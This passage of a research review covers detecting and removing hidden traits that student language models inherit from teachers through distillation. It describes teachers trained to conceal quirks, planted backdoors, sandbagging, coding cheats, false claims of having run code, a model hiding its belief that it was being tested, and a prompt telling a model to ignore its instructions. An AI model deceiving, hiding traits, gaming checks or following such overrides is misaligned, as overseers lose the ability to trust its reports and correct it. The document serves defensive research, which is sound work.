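The figures are average confession rates over the 14 quirks. For each student, the researchers used the highest rate among the copies they saved during training, which gave the students more chances at a high rate than the teachers had. They did the same for the control student, which was trained from the ordinary Llama teacher. Under direct questioning, the control student matched 12 of the 14 quirks in at most 1.5% of its answers. It matched the other two, promoting itself and trying to make users emotionally attached, in 16.5%, while the students of teachers with those quirks confessed in 97% and 100%. The vague goals that Llama makes up happen to resemble these two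 quirks.

For a few quirks, students' confessions rose early in training and then fell. The researchers suspect that the students learned the quirk before they learned to hide it. The fall largely disappeared in students whose teachers had never been trained to hide anything. The finished student may be the least likely to confess, so a developer looking for evidence should question copies saved throughout training.

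Most of the knowledge seems to have passed without being visible in the data. The share of training answers that showed the quirk ranged from about 0.01% to over 80%, and students of the more open teachers did confess more. But deleting every answer that a judge flagged did not significantly change the confession rates. One teacher became more excitable as a conversation went on, which answers to single questions can't show. Its students described this habit in over 80% of their answers under direct questioning, compared with 22.5% for the teacher.

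The method worked poorly in two other settings. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same answers, which had a different base from the teachers, confessed 18% of the time under direct questioning, less often than the teachers did. A 70-billion-parameter student that shared the teachers' base but had different post-training confessed 63% of the time. Sharing a base therefore probably matters more than matching the teachers exactly, though the smaller model's size may have contributed to its low rate.

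The results were also weak for teachers that had learned concealment through KTO, a training method that uses single answers labelled as good or bad. These teachers confessed 0.3% of the time and their students 7%. KTO may have taught a stronger habit of hiding, or it may have damaged the teachers' knowledge of their quirks. Prasanna and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, partly because when they used a tool that turns activations into text, the quirk appeared in its output only 5 to 6% of the time for these teachers, compared with 32 to 41% for the others.

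To test whether the confessions would help someone who didn't know the quirk, the researchers gave sets of answers to a second model and asked it to describe any hidden behaviour. Given three answers to direct questions, it identified at least the right topic in 78% of attempts for students and 38% for teachers. Given 50 answers, it described the quirk exactly in 49% of attempts for students and 62% for teachers. The students' answers revealed the topic sooner but were vaguer about the details. For example, they showed a concern for animal welfare but didn't mention withholding information from users who might hurt animals.

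The second model often raised false alarms. When shown 50 answers from the control student, it correctly concluded that nothing was hidden in only 18% of attempts. Under the prompt that encouraged honesty, it cleared the untrained Llama about half the time. A developer therefore learns about a teacher by comparing its student with the control. If only the suspect teacher's student keeps describing the same quirk, that is good reason to test the teacher for it. If neither student does, the teacher may still have a quirk that it can't describe, or one that didn't pass to a student with a different base. A student can also describe a tendency without acting on it, so the developer has to check its behaviour too.

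The family research suggested that a model may be unable to detect a trait it has inherited. These results qualify that suggestion, because the 70-billion-parameter students could often describe their inherited traits. However, distinguishing their accurate descriptions from invented ones required comparing them with another model's descriptions.

### Comparing activations before and after training

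Looking for a trait in a student's activations has worked better than Hadley and Gultepe's method of looking for it in the activations that the data produce. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after training, and found the trait in the differences even when the models were processing unrelated text.

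Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both models on 10,000 samples of web text. It subtracts the original model's activations from the trained model's at each of the first five tokens and averages the differences. To interpret these averages, the researchers insert one into a neutral prompt to see which words it makes likely, and add it to the trained model's activations to see what the model writes. For a Qwen model trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, the likely words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the average added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by starting to describe a cosy coffee for cat lovers.

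An AI agent that could see these results identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. But only one of the study's 33 models had learned a preference from numbers, and all 33 had trained on narrow data. The researchers suspect that the signal comes from overfitting to something every example has in common. The signal mostly disappeared when they mixed unrelated text into the training data. A distillation dataset that covers mathematics, code and conversation might therefore leave no readable signal, even if the student has picked up the trait.

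### Traits that appear only under certain conditions

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, designed a search for behaviour that appears only with a trigger. They take a trusted model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's usual processing, but it never sees the trigger, so it doesn't learn the hidden part. The researchers then run both models on other prompts and score each prompt $x$ by how far apart they are,

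$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\bigl(1-\cos(h^{r}_{l}(x),\,h^{s}_{l}(x))\bigr),$$

where $h^{r}_{l}$ and $h^{s}_{l}$ are the trusted and suspect models' activations at layer $l$. For a distilled student, the natural choice of trusted model is the one it started from.

In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts, none of which contained the exact trigger. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 above. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups could have guessed the trigger.

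The method gave clear signals for all eight models with backdoors, for a model that deliberately did badly on tests, and for one that cheated at coding. It was much weaker on political censorship. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-7B, neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten. A trigger made of random characters has no similar prompts that would reveal it, and the trusted model would learn any trait that shows up on ordinary prompts. The tested models all had seven to nine billion parameters, and the researchers had deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

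A developer who suspects a particular behaviour can measure how easily the student learns it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small, random share of its trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour, even if it is hidden, should need fewer weight changes to show it. Their score is the strength of the behaviour after this restricted training divided by its strength after unrestricted training.

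An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained the model on each behaviour and let only 5% of its weights change, the score was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two. The method also distinguished five models with planted behaviours from their controls, which ten kinds of trick prompt had failed to do. The result depends heavily on the share of weights, because no model learns anything if too few can change and every model learns the behaviour equally well if too many can. Since the training changes the model, the developer should use a copy. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, so its practical value is still uncertain.

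### Reading activations as text

Natural language autoencoders turn a model's activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced them. One copy of the model describes an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain useful information. Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

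In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a tool that describes activations in words. They gave it the difference between a trained model's activations and the original model's. Some of the trained models had learned to keep a secret word. For most of these models, the tool's descriptions named the word without the model having to write anything first. Controls mattered here too, because the tool mentioned "book" for nearly every model, whatever its secret was.

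The tool did less well on models with emergent misalignment. An AI agent used each method's output to describe what the training had taught, and a judge graded the agent's account from 1 to 5. The average was 2.67 with the text descriptions, 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, and 1.80 when the agent could only chat with the models. The text descriptions tended to open with remarks about style, such as "Blog-style article tone", and to mention the subject of the training only in passing. An autoencoder built for one model usually still worked after light fine-tuning, but it became unusable on a Qwen model that had trained on trillions more tokens, mostly of code. A developer might therefore have to build a new one after a large distillation run.

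The descriptions can also be wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, as the usual training continues, the explanations predict what the model will do more accurately but also include more details that the context doesn't support. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended the tool to use activations from several layers and positions, handle long transcripts better and produce fewer false statements. They also found that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

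Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text in some of the monitors it runs on its deployed models, but Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Lindsey explains that the company wants these tools because its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Tests that rely on reading what a student writes may therefore become less informative.

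### Combining students from different sources

Instead of finding a trait and removing it, a developer can train several students and use only what they agree on. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, start from datasets that teach the same skill but come from different sources, and train one student on each. At every step of an answer, all the students give their probabilities for the next token. The simplest rule keeps the lowest probability that any student gives to each token $v$, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

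$$\pi_{\min}(v)\;\propto\;\min_i \pi_i(v).$$

Suppose a model asked for its favourite animal could answer only "panda", "eagle" or "dog". One student, whose teacher favoured pandas, gives these answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Another, whose teacher favoured eagles, gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Taking the lower probability for each answer gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 after rescaling. Averaging the two students would have given pandas and eagles 0.35 each. A second rule changes the base model's score for a token only if every student moved that score in the same direction, and then by the smallest of their changes.

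Narang and colleagues tested this second rule on students that had picked up a preference for pandas or eagles from training on numbers, and had also learned a harmless habit of ending answers with a joke. The combined students used the joke's label in 88% of answers. Together, the two animals came up only 1.6 percentage points more often than in the base model. Running every student for each token takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained a new student on the combined answers. It used the label in 86% of its answers and mentioned the animals 0.6 points more often than the base model.

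In a more practical test, four students learned to classify users' requests. Even when three of them had also learned from bad medical advice, the fresh student gave bad advice at most 5% of the time, because the fourth could block what the others had learned. The fresh student classified at least 86% of requests correctly, up from 66% for the base model.

Agreement doesn't show that something is right, however. A developer can loosen the rule to require only three of four students to agree, which keeps skills that one source failed to teach. In a version of the medical test with that rule, the combined students gave bad advice in 1 of 80 answers when one of them had learned it, 13 when two had, and 36 when three had. The method therefore can't remove a flaw that all the sources share, as they would if every dataset came from one flawed teacher. STIFLE suits that case better because it treats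 whatever one teacher's students have in common as a possible flaw, while consensus requires teachers with different flaws.

### A testing sequence

A developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. Train a control student with the same settings, then measure abilities and known traits in the student, the control and their starting model.
2. Repeat the tests in the format of the training data, under the product's own system prompt, and in long conversations.
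3. Question the student and the control about hidden goals, including copies saved during training, and test for anything that only the student admits.
4. Compare the student's activations with its starting model's on unrelated text. If the teacher has produced data for several tasks, run STIFLE as well.
5. Search for conditional behaviour by matching activations, and use restricted fine-tuning to check any particular suspicion.
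6. If a trait turns up, retrain from the base model with rewritten data, or subtract the trait's direction where retraining costs too much. Then repeat every test, including those of ability.

For a serious trait, retraining the student is safer than subtracting the direction that represents the trait, because the evidence for subtraction comes from animal preferences. Subtraction could also leave a hidden trigger in place if the direction represents only the trait's everyday form.

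The value of a clean result depends on how often the tests catch flawed students. The developer can estimate this rate by planting traits in other students, some that always show and some that appear only under certain conditions, and putting those students through the same sequence of tests. Suppose that one in five students from similar teachers has a serious hidden trait, and that the tests catch 80% of these students and raise a false alarm on 10% of the others. A clean result then lowers the chance that this student is flawed from 20% to about 5%. If the tests catch only 30% of flawed students, which is plausible for a trait with a rare trigger, the chance is still about 16%. Planted traits are probably easier to find than accidental ones, so the real catch rate may be lower than the estimate and the remaining risk higher.

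A clean result applies only to the student that the developer tested. The eight-billion-parameter students confessed less often than their teachers, even though every teacher had a quirk. Another student trained on the same teacher's outputs would need its own test, particularly if it shares the teacher's base model.

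## Keeping a removed flaw out of later generations

A student that passes all its tests may write training data for another model, which may do the same for a third. Whether a successful repair lasts depends on how much of a trait each model passes to the next and how much of it each new model acquires from other sources.

### The arithmetic of repeated transmission

Suppose a model shows a trait in a share $x_n$ of its answers. A fraction $t$ of that rate passes to the next model, and each generation adds an amount $a$ from other sources, such as pretraining or a badly designed reward:

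$$x_{n+1}=a+t\,x_n.$$

The rate stops changing when $x=a+tx$, so it settles at $a/(1-t)$, which is 5% when $t=0.6$ and $a$ is 2 percentage points. If a developer removes the trait completely from one model and changes nothing else, the next three models show it at 2%, 3.2% and 3.9%, as the rate climbs back toward 5%.

Halving $t$ lowers the final rate to about 2.9%, and halving $a$ lowers it to 2.5%. When more of the trait passes on, halving $t$ helps more than halving $a$. At $t=0.9$ the rate settles at 20%, and halving $t$ cuts that to 3.6%, while halving $a$ only cuts it to 10%. If $t$ is 1 or more, the rate keeps rising until something else stops it.

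These numbers are illustrative, and real transfer need not be linear. Konig and colleagues' Llama students, for example, picked up almost none of their teacher's damage when it was mild but about a third when it was severe. A developer can still roughly estimate $a$ and $t$ for its own models by training one student from a teacher with the trait and one from a teacher without it. If the teachers show the trait 20% and 0% of the time, and their students show it 14% and 2% of the time, then $a$ is 2 points and $t$ is $(14-2)/20=0.6$.

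### Drift towards what learners favour

Some of what each generation adds can come from the learner itself. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studied iterated learning, in which people learn a language from others who learned it the same way. In the paper's model, each learner starts with a prior $p(h)$, the probability it gives to each possible language $h$ before hearing anything. After hearing data $d$, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the new probabilities $p(h\mid d)$, picks a language at random according to them, and produces data for the next learner.

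Griffiths and Kalish proved that such a chain converges to the prior. The central step is short. If one generation's languages are distributed according to the prior, the next generation's are too:

$$\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\sum_h p(d\mid h)\,p(h)=\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\,p(d)=p(h').$$

Suppose learners give a bad habit a prior probability of 10%, and each sees a single answer from its teacher. A teacher with the habit shows it in 80% of answers, and a teacher without it produces something that looks like it in 20%. If the first teacher has the habit, the chance that each successive learner has it is 25%, then 13%, then 10%. If the first teacher doesn't have it, the chance is 8%, then 10%. Both cases settle at about 10%, so cleaning the first teacher makes no difference in the long run. This is the linear model with $t$ about 0.17 and $a$ about 8.3 points. If each learner saw more answers, $t$ would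 be higher and the drift toward 10% slower.

In *Iterated Learning* (2007), Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky confirmed the prediction with chains of people, each of whom learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Within four generations, the chains arrived at a rising straight line, whatever relationship they had started with.

A language model's base model and training method are the closest thing it has to a prior. If pretraining inclined the base model towards a habit, the habit can return even after the developer has cleaned the fine-tuning data. The theorem may not apply exactly, because nobody has shown that language models learn by sampling hypotheses from a Bayesian posterior. Learners that instead always choose the most probable hypothesis can end up exaggerating their prior.

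Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the idea on Llama and Mistral models with seven billion parameters. Over ten generations, they fine-tuned the same base model on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. In chains that began with ordinary text, the score peaked at 0.47 and fell to 0.31. In chains that began with artificially regular text, it peaked at 0.54 and fell to 0.33, so very different starting data produced similar final scores. The structure lasted only when the researchers kept the best 70% of passages in each generation, as scored by another model on tasks such as answering questions. Keeping a random 70% didn't preserve it. This is a reason for developers to check the data in every generation instead of relying on one clean start.

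### Traits over several generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to name the owl, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a new copy of the original model on the lists that contained only digits and punctuation. Each student then wrote the numbers for the next. Across three chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% for the teachers to 55.6% for the first students and 21.1% for the tenth generation. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

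If each generation had mentioned owls 55.6% as often as the one before, the tenth would have mentioned them only 0.3% of the time. The first step was unusual because the teachers had trained on text about owls, while the students trained only on numbers. After that, each generation kept about 86% of the previous one's rate at first and about 93% later. The chains were also favourable cases, because the team chose two of the three teachers on the grounds that most of their output passed the filter. Two other teachers with the same training wrote so many words among the numbers that the filter discarded about 98% of their output.

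The trait could also be present without showing. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction on every prompt. The researchers then took the difference between each student's activations and the original model's, and added it to the original model. That model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, averaged over the three chains, with the system prompt still empty and the addition at its strongest. Nobody has yet tested whether a student that never shows the trait can pass it on.

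Gender stereotypes grew over successive generations, unlike the preference for owls, because base models already contain them. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a very small Qwen model on 27,752 biographies, then had it complete the openings of those biographies and trained on the results. They did this five times. Their bias score measures how much the model's accuracy at recognising a person's profession differs between men and women. It rose from 13.2 to 19.4 when each generation continued from the previous one's weights, and to 17.9 when each generation started afresh.

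Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias rises before the usual signs of damage appear. This held in the first generation, when the bias score reached 15.8 and accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed, but by the fifth generation accuracy had dropped from 42% to 32%. They also note that the model got better at predicting its training text. This is weak reassurance, because the text was written by a model and became easier to predict with each generation.

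Starting afresh did not reliably help. In a second version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The bias score ended at 18.9 with fresh starts and 13.5 with continuous training, though by then the continuously trained model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

Fresh starts look more useful for traits that the base model doesn't share. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a mystical, gushing tone, and repeatedly trained new models on the outputs. With supervised fine-tuning from the same initial model each time, most traits held steady or faded, and the mystical tone lasted at least 20 rounds when there was enough data. Traits rarely grew stronger, and the growth was hard to reproduce. One model became steadily more superstitious until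 it was writing mostly lucky emojis, but none of ten repeats with different random seeds showed the same growth.

Preference training was more dangerous. Roe and colleagues used DPO, with the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected. When each round continued from the last round's weights, traits often grew with each round while the answers stayed fairly coherent. Restarting each round from the initial model nearly always prevented this. The setup imitates a company whose users keep preferring the newest model's manner, and sycophancy is an obvious example of a trait that could grow this way. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds build on one another.

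### Suppressing a trait and removing it

Training can stop a model from showing a flaw while leaving the flaw easy to bring back. The clearest test is to train the repaired model on examples of the flaw and see whether it learns the flaw faster than a model that never had it. If it does, the repair only suppressed the flaw.

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly two flaws return in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. They taught one copy to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints to wrong answers, and trained another on insecure code to give it emergent misalignment. Before repair, the first changed a correct answer to the hinted one 70.3% of the time, and the second gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time.

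They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and with their own variant, PEARL. PEARL makes the model continue from partway through a misaligned answer and rewards it for recovering.

| Repair | Cheating after repair | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | Misaligned answers after repair | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
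|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% | 1.0% | Under 2% |

The second column of results matters most for ordinary development because it shows cheating nearly doubling after training unrelated to cheating. Even then, all three repaired models followed such hints less often than the original model, which did so 26.1% of the time. The unrelated training barely affected general misalignment. In a smaller Qwen model, however, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples.

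Editing the weights may also suppress a trait without removing it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model protected by such an edit became misaligned again when given a prompt resembling those used for inoculation, although the researchers tested this at only one setting.

### Distilling after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove a capability from a model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned something removes the underlying capability. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean,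 the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

In practice, developers have no perfectly clean model to use as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher they had treated with one of three standard unlearning methods. They distilled it into a student with random weights, using unlabelled pretraining data. The students resisted relearning far better than their teachers did, both for Korean and for multiplication and division. The result was weaker when unlearning had damaged the teacher's other skills.

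Training from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and then repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). More damage gave more lasting removal and cost more to repair. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computation, and needed labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That is still far more than ordinary fine-tuning costs.

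Results were weaker in a test on hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The method made relearning harder, but general knowledge scores fell by almost five points, and some rival methods had a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* called the partial-damage results underwhelming and argued that distilling from an unlearned teacher is much like using that teacher to filter the data.

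*DUET* (2026) later tested a related idea against adversarial prompts. A model instructed not to answer questions about Harry Potter scored 4.5 on them, but 37.6 when the user told it to ignore its instructions. A student distilled from the instructed model scored 6.0 without that prompt and 7.3 with it. This is a milder test than relearning, because the attacker can't change the weights.

In a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee suggests that a new student of a deceptive teacher might learn only the good behaviour the teacher puts on. The experiments removed only knowledge and skills, so the claim about character is a conjecture. The student would also have to start from random weights rather than from a new copy of the teacher's base model, because hidden quirks passed readily to students with the same base, and *Beyond Owls* reports that backdoors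 can too. Even random weights don't protect against a flaw that is visible in the teacher's answers.

### Records and repeated tests

A developer can only break a chain of transmission if it knows what the chain is. For each model, it needs to record at least the following:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Which model and checkpoint wrote each batch of data, from which base, under which system prompt | Finding every later model that trained on a flawed one's answers |
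| Which models judged, filtered or paraphrased the data | Tracing traits that came through a judge's scores or a paraphrase |
| Each writer's known traits, their rates, and the tests used | Noticing a slow return, and estimating $t$ and $a$ |
| What staff deleted or rewrote, and which model wrote the replacements | Checking for the replacement model's own flaws |
| Which weights each training run started from | Limiting rounds of preference training that build on one another |
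| Any inoculation prompts, and every trait removed so far | Deciding which tests the next model must repeat |

If a model later turns out to be deceptive, a developer can use the first record to look up every answer the model wrote, which a word search like the one for goblins couldn't do.

The developer should repeat the test on the next model for every trait removed from its ancestors, even one absent for several generations. The test should be run with the system prompt used in training, with no system prompt, and with any old inoculation prompt. In the linear example, the trait comes back in 2% of answers, so about 150 answers give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Telling whether a rise from 2% to 3.2% is more than chance takes about 2,800 answers from each model. Keeping the same questions and judge makes the rates comparable, but the developer should also add new questions in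 case the old ones have leaked into the training data.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders see very little of this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, all providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content, based on an official template. The Commission designed the summary mainly to make training data more transparent and to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, rather than to trace inherited flaws.

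Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "Model dependencies" as "Not applicable", but other models may still have written some of the training data. *Claude Opus 5*, AI Accountability Lab's assessment of the summary, criticises Anthropic for not listing the models it used to generate synthetic data. In its description of the training data, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 includes "synthetic data generated by other models" without naming those models. A company that trains on the outputs of these Claude models can't look up which models they learned from, so it has to test for inherited traits itself.
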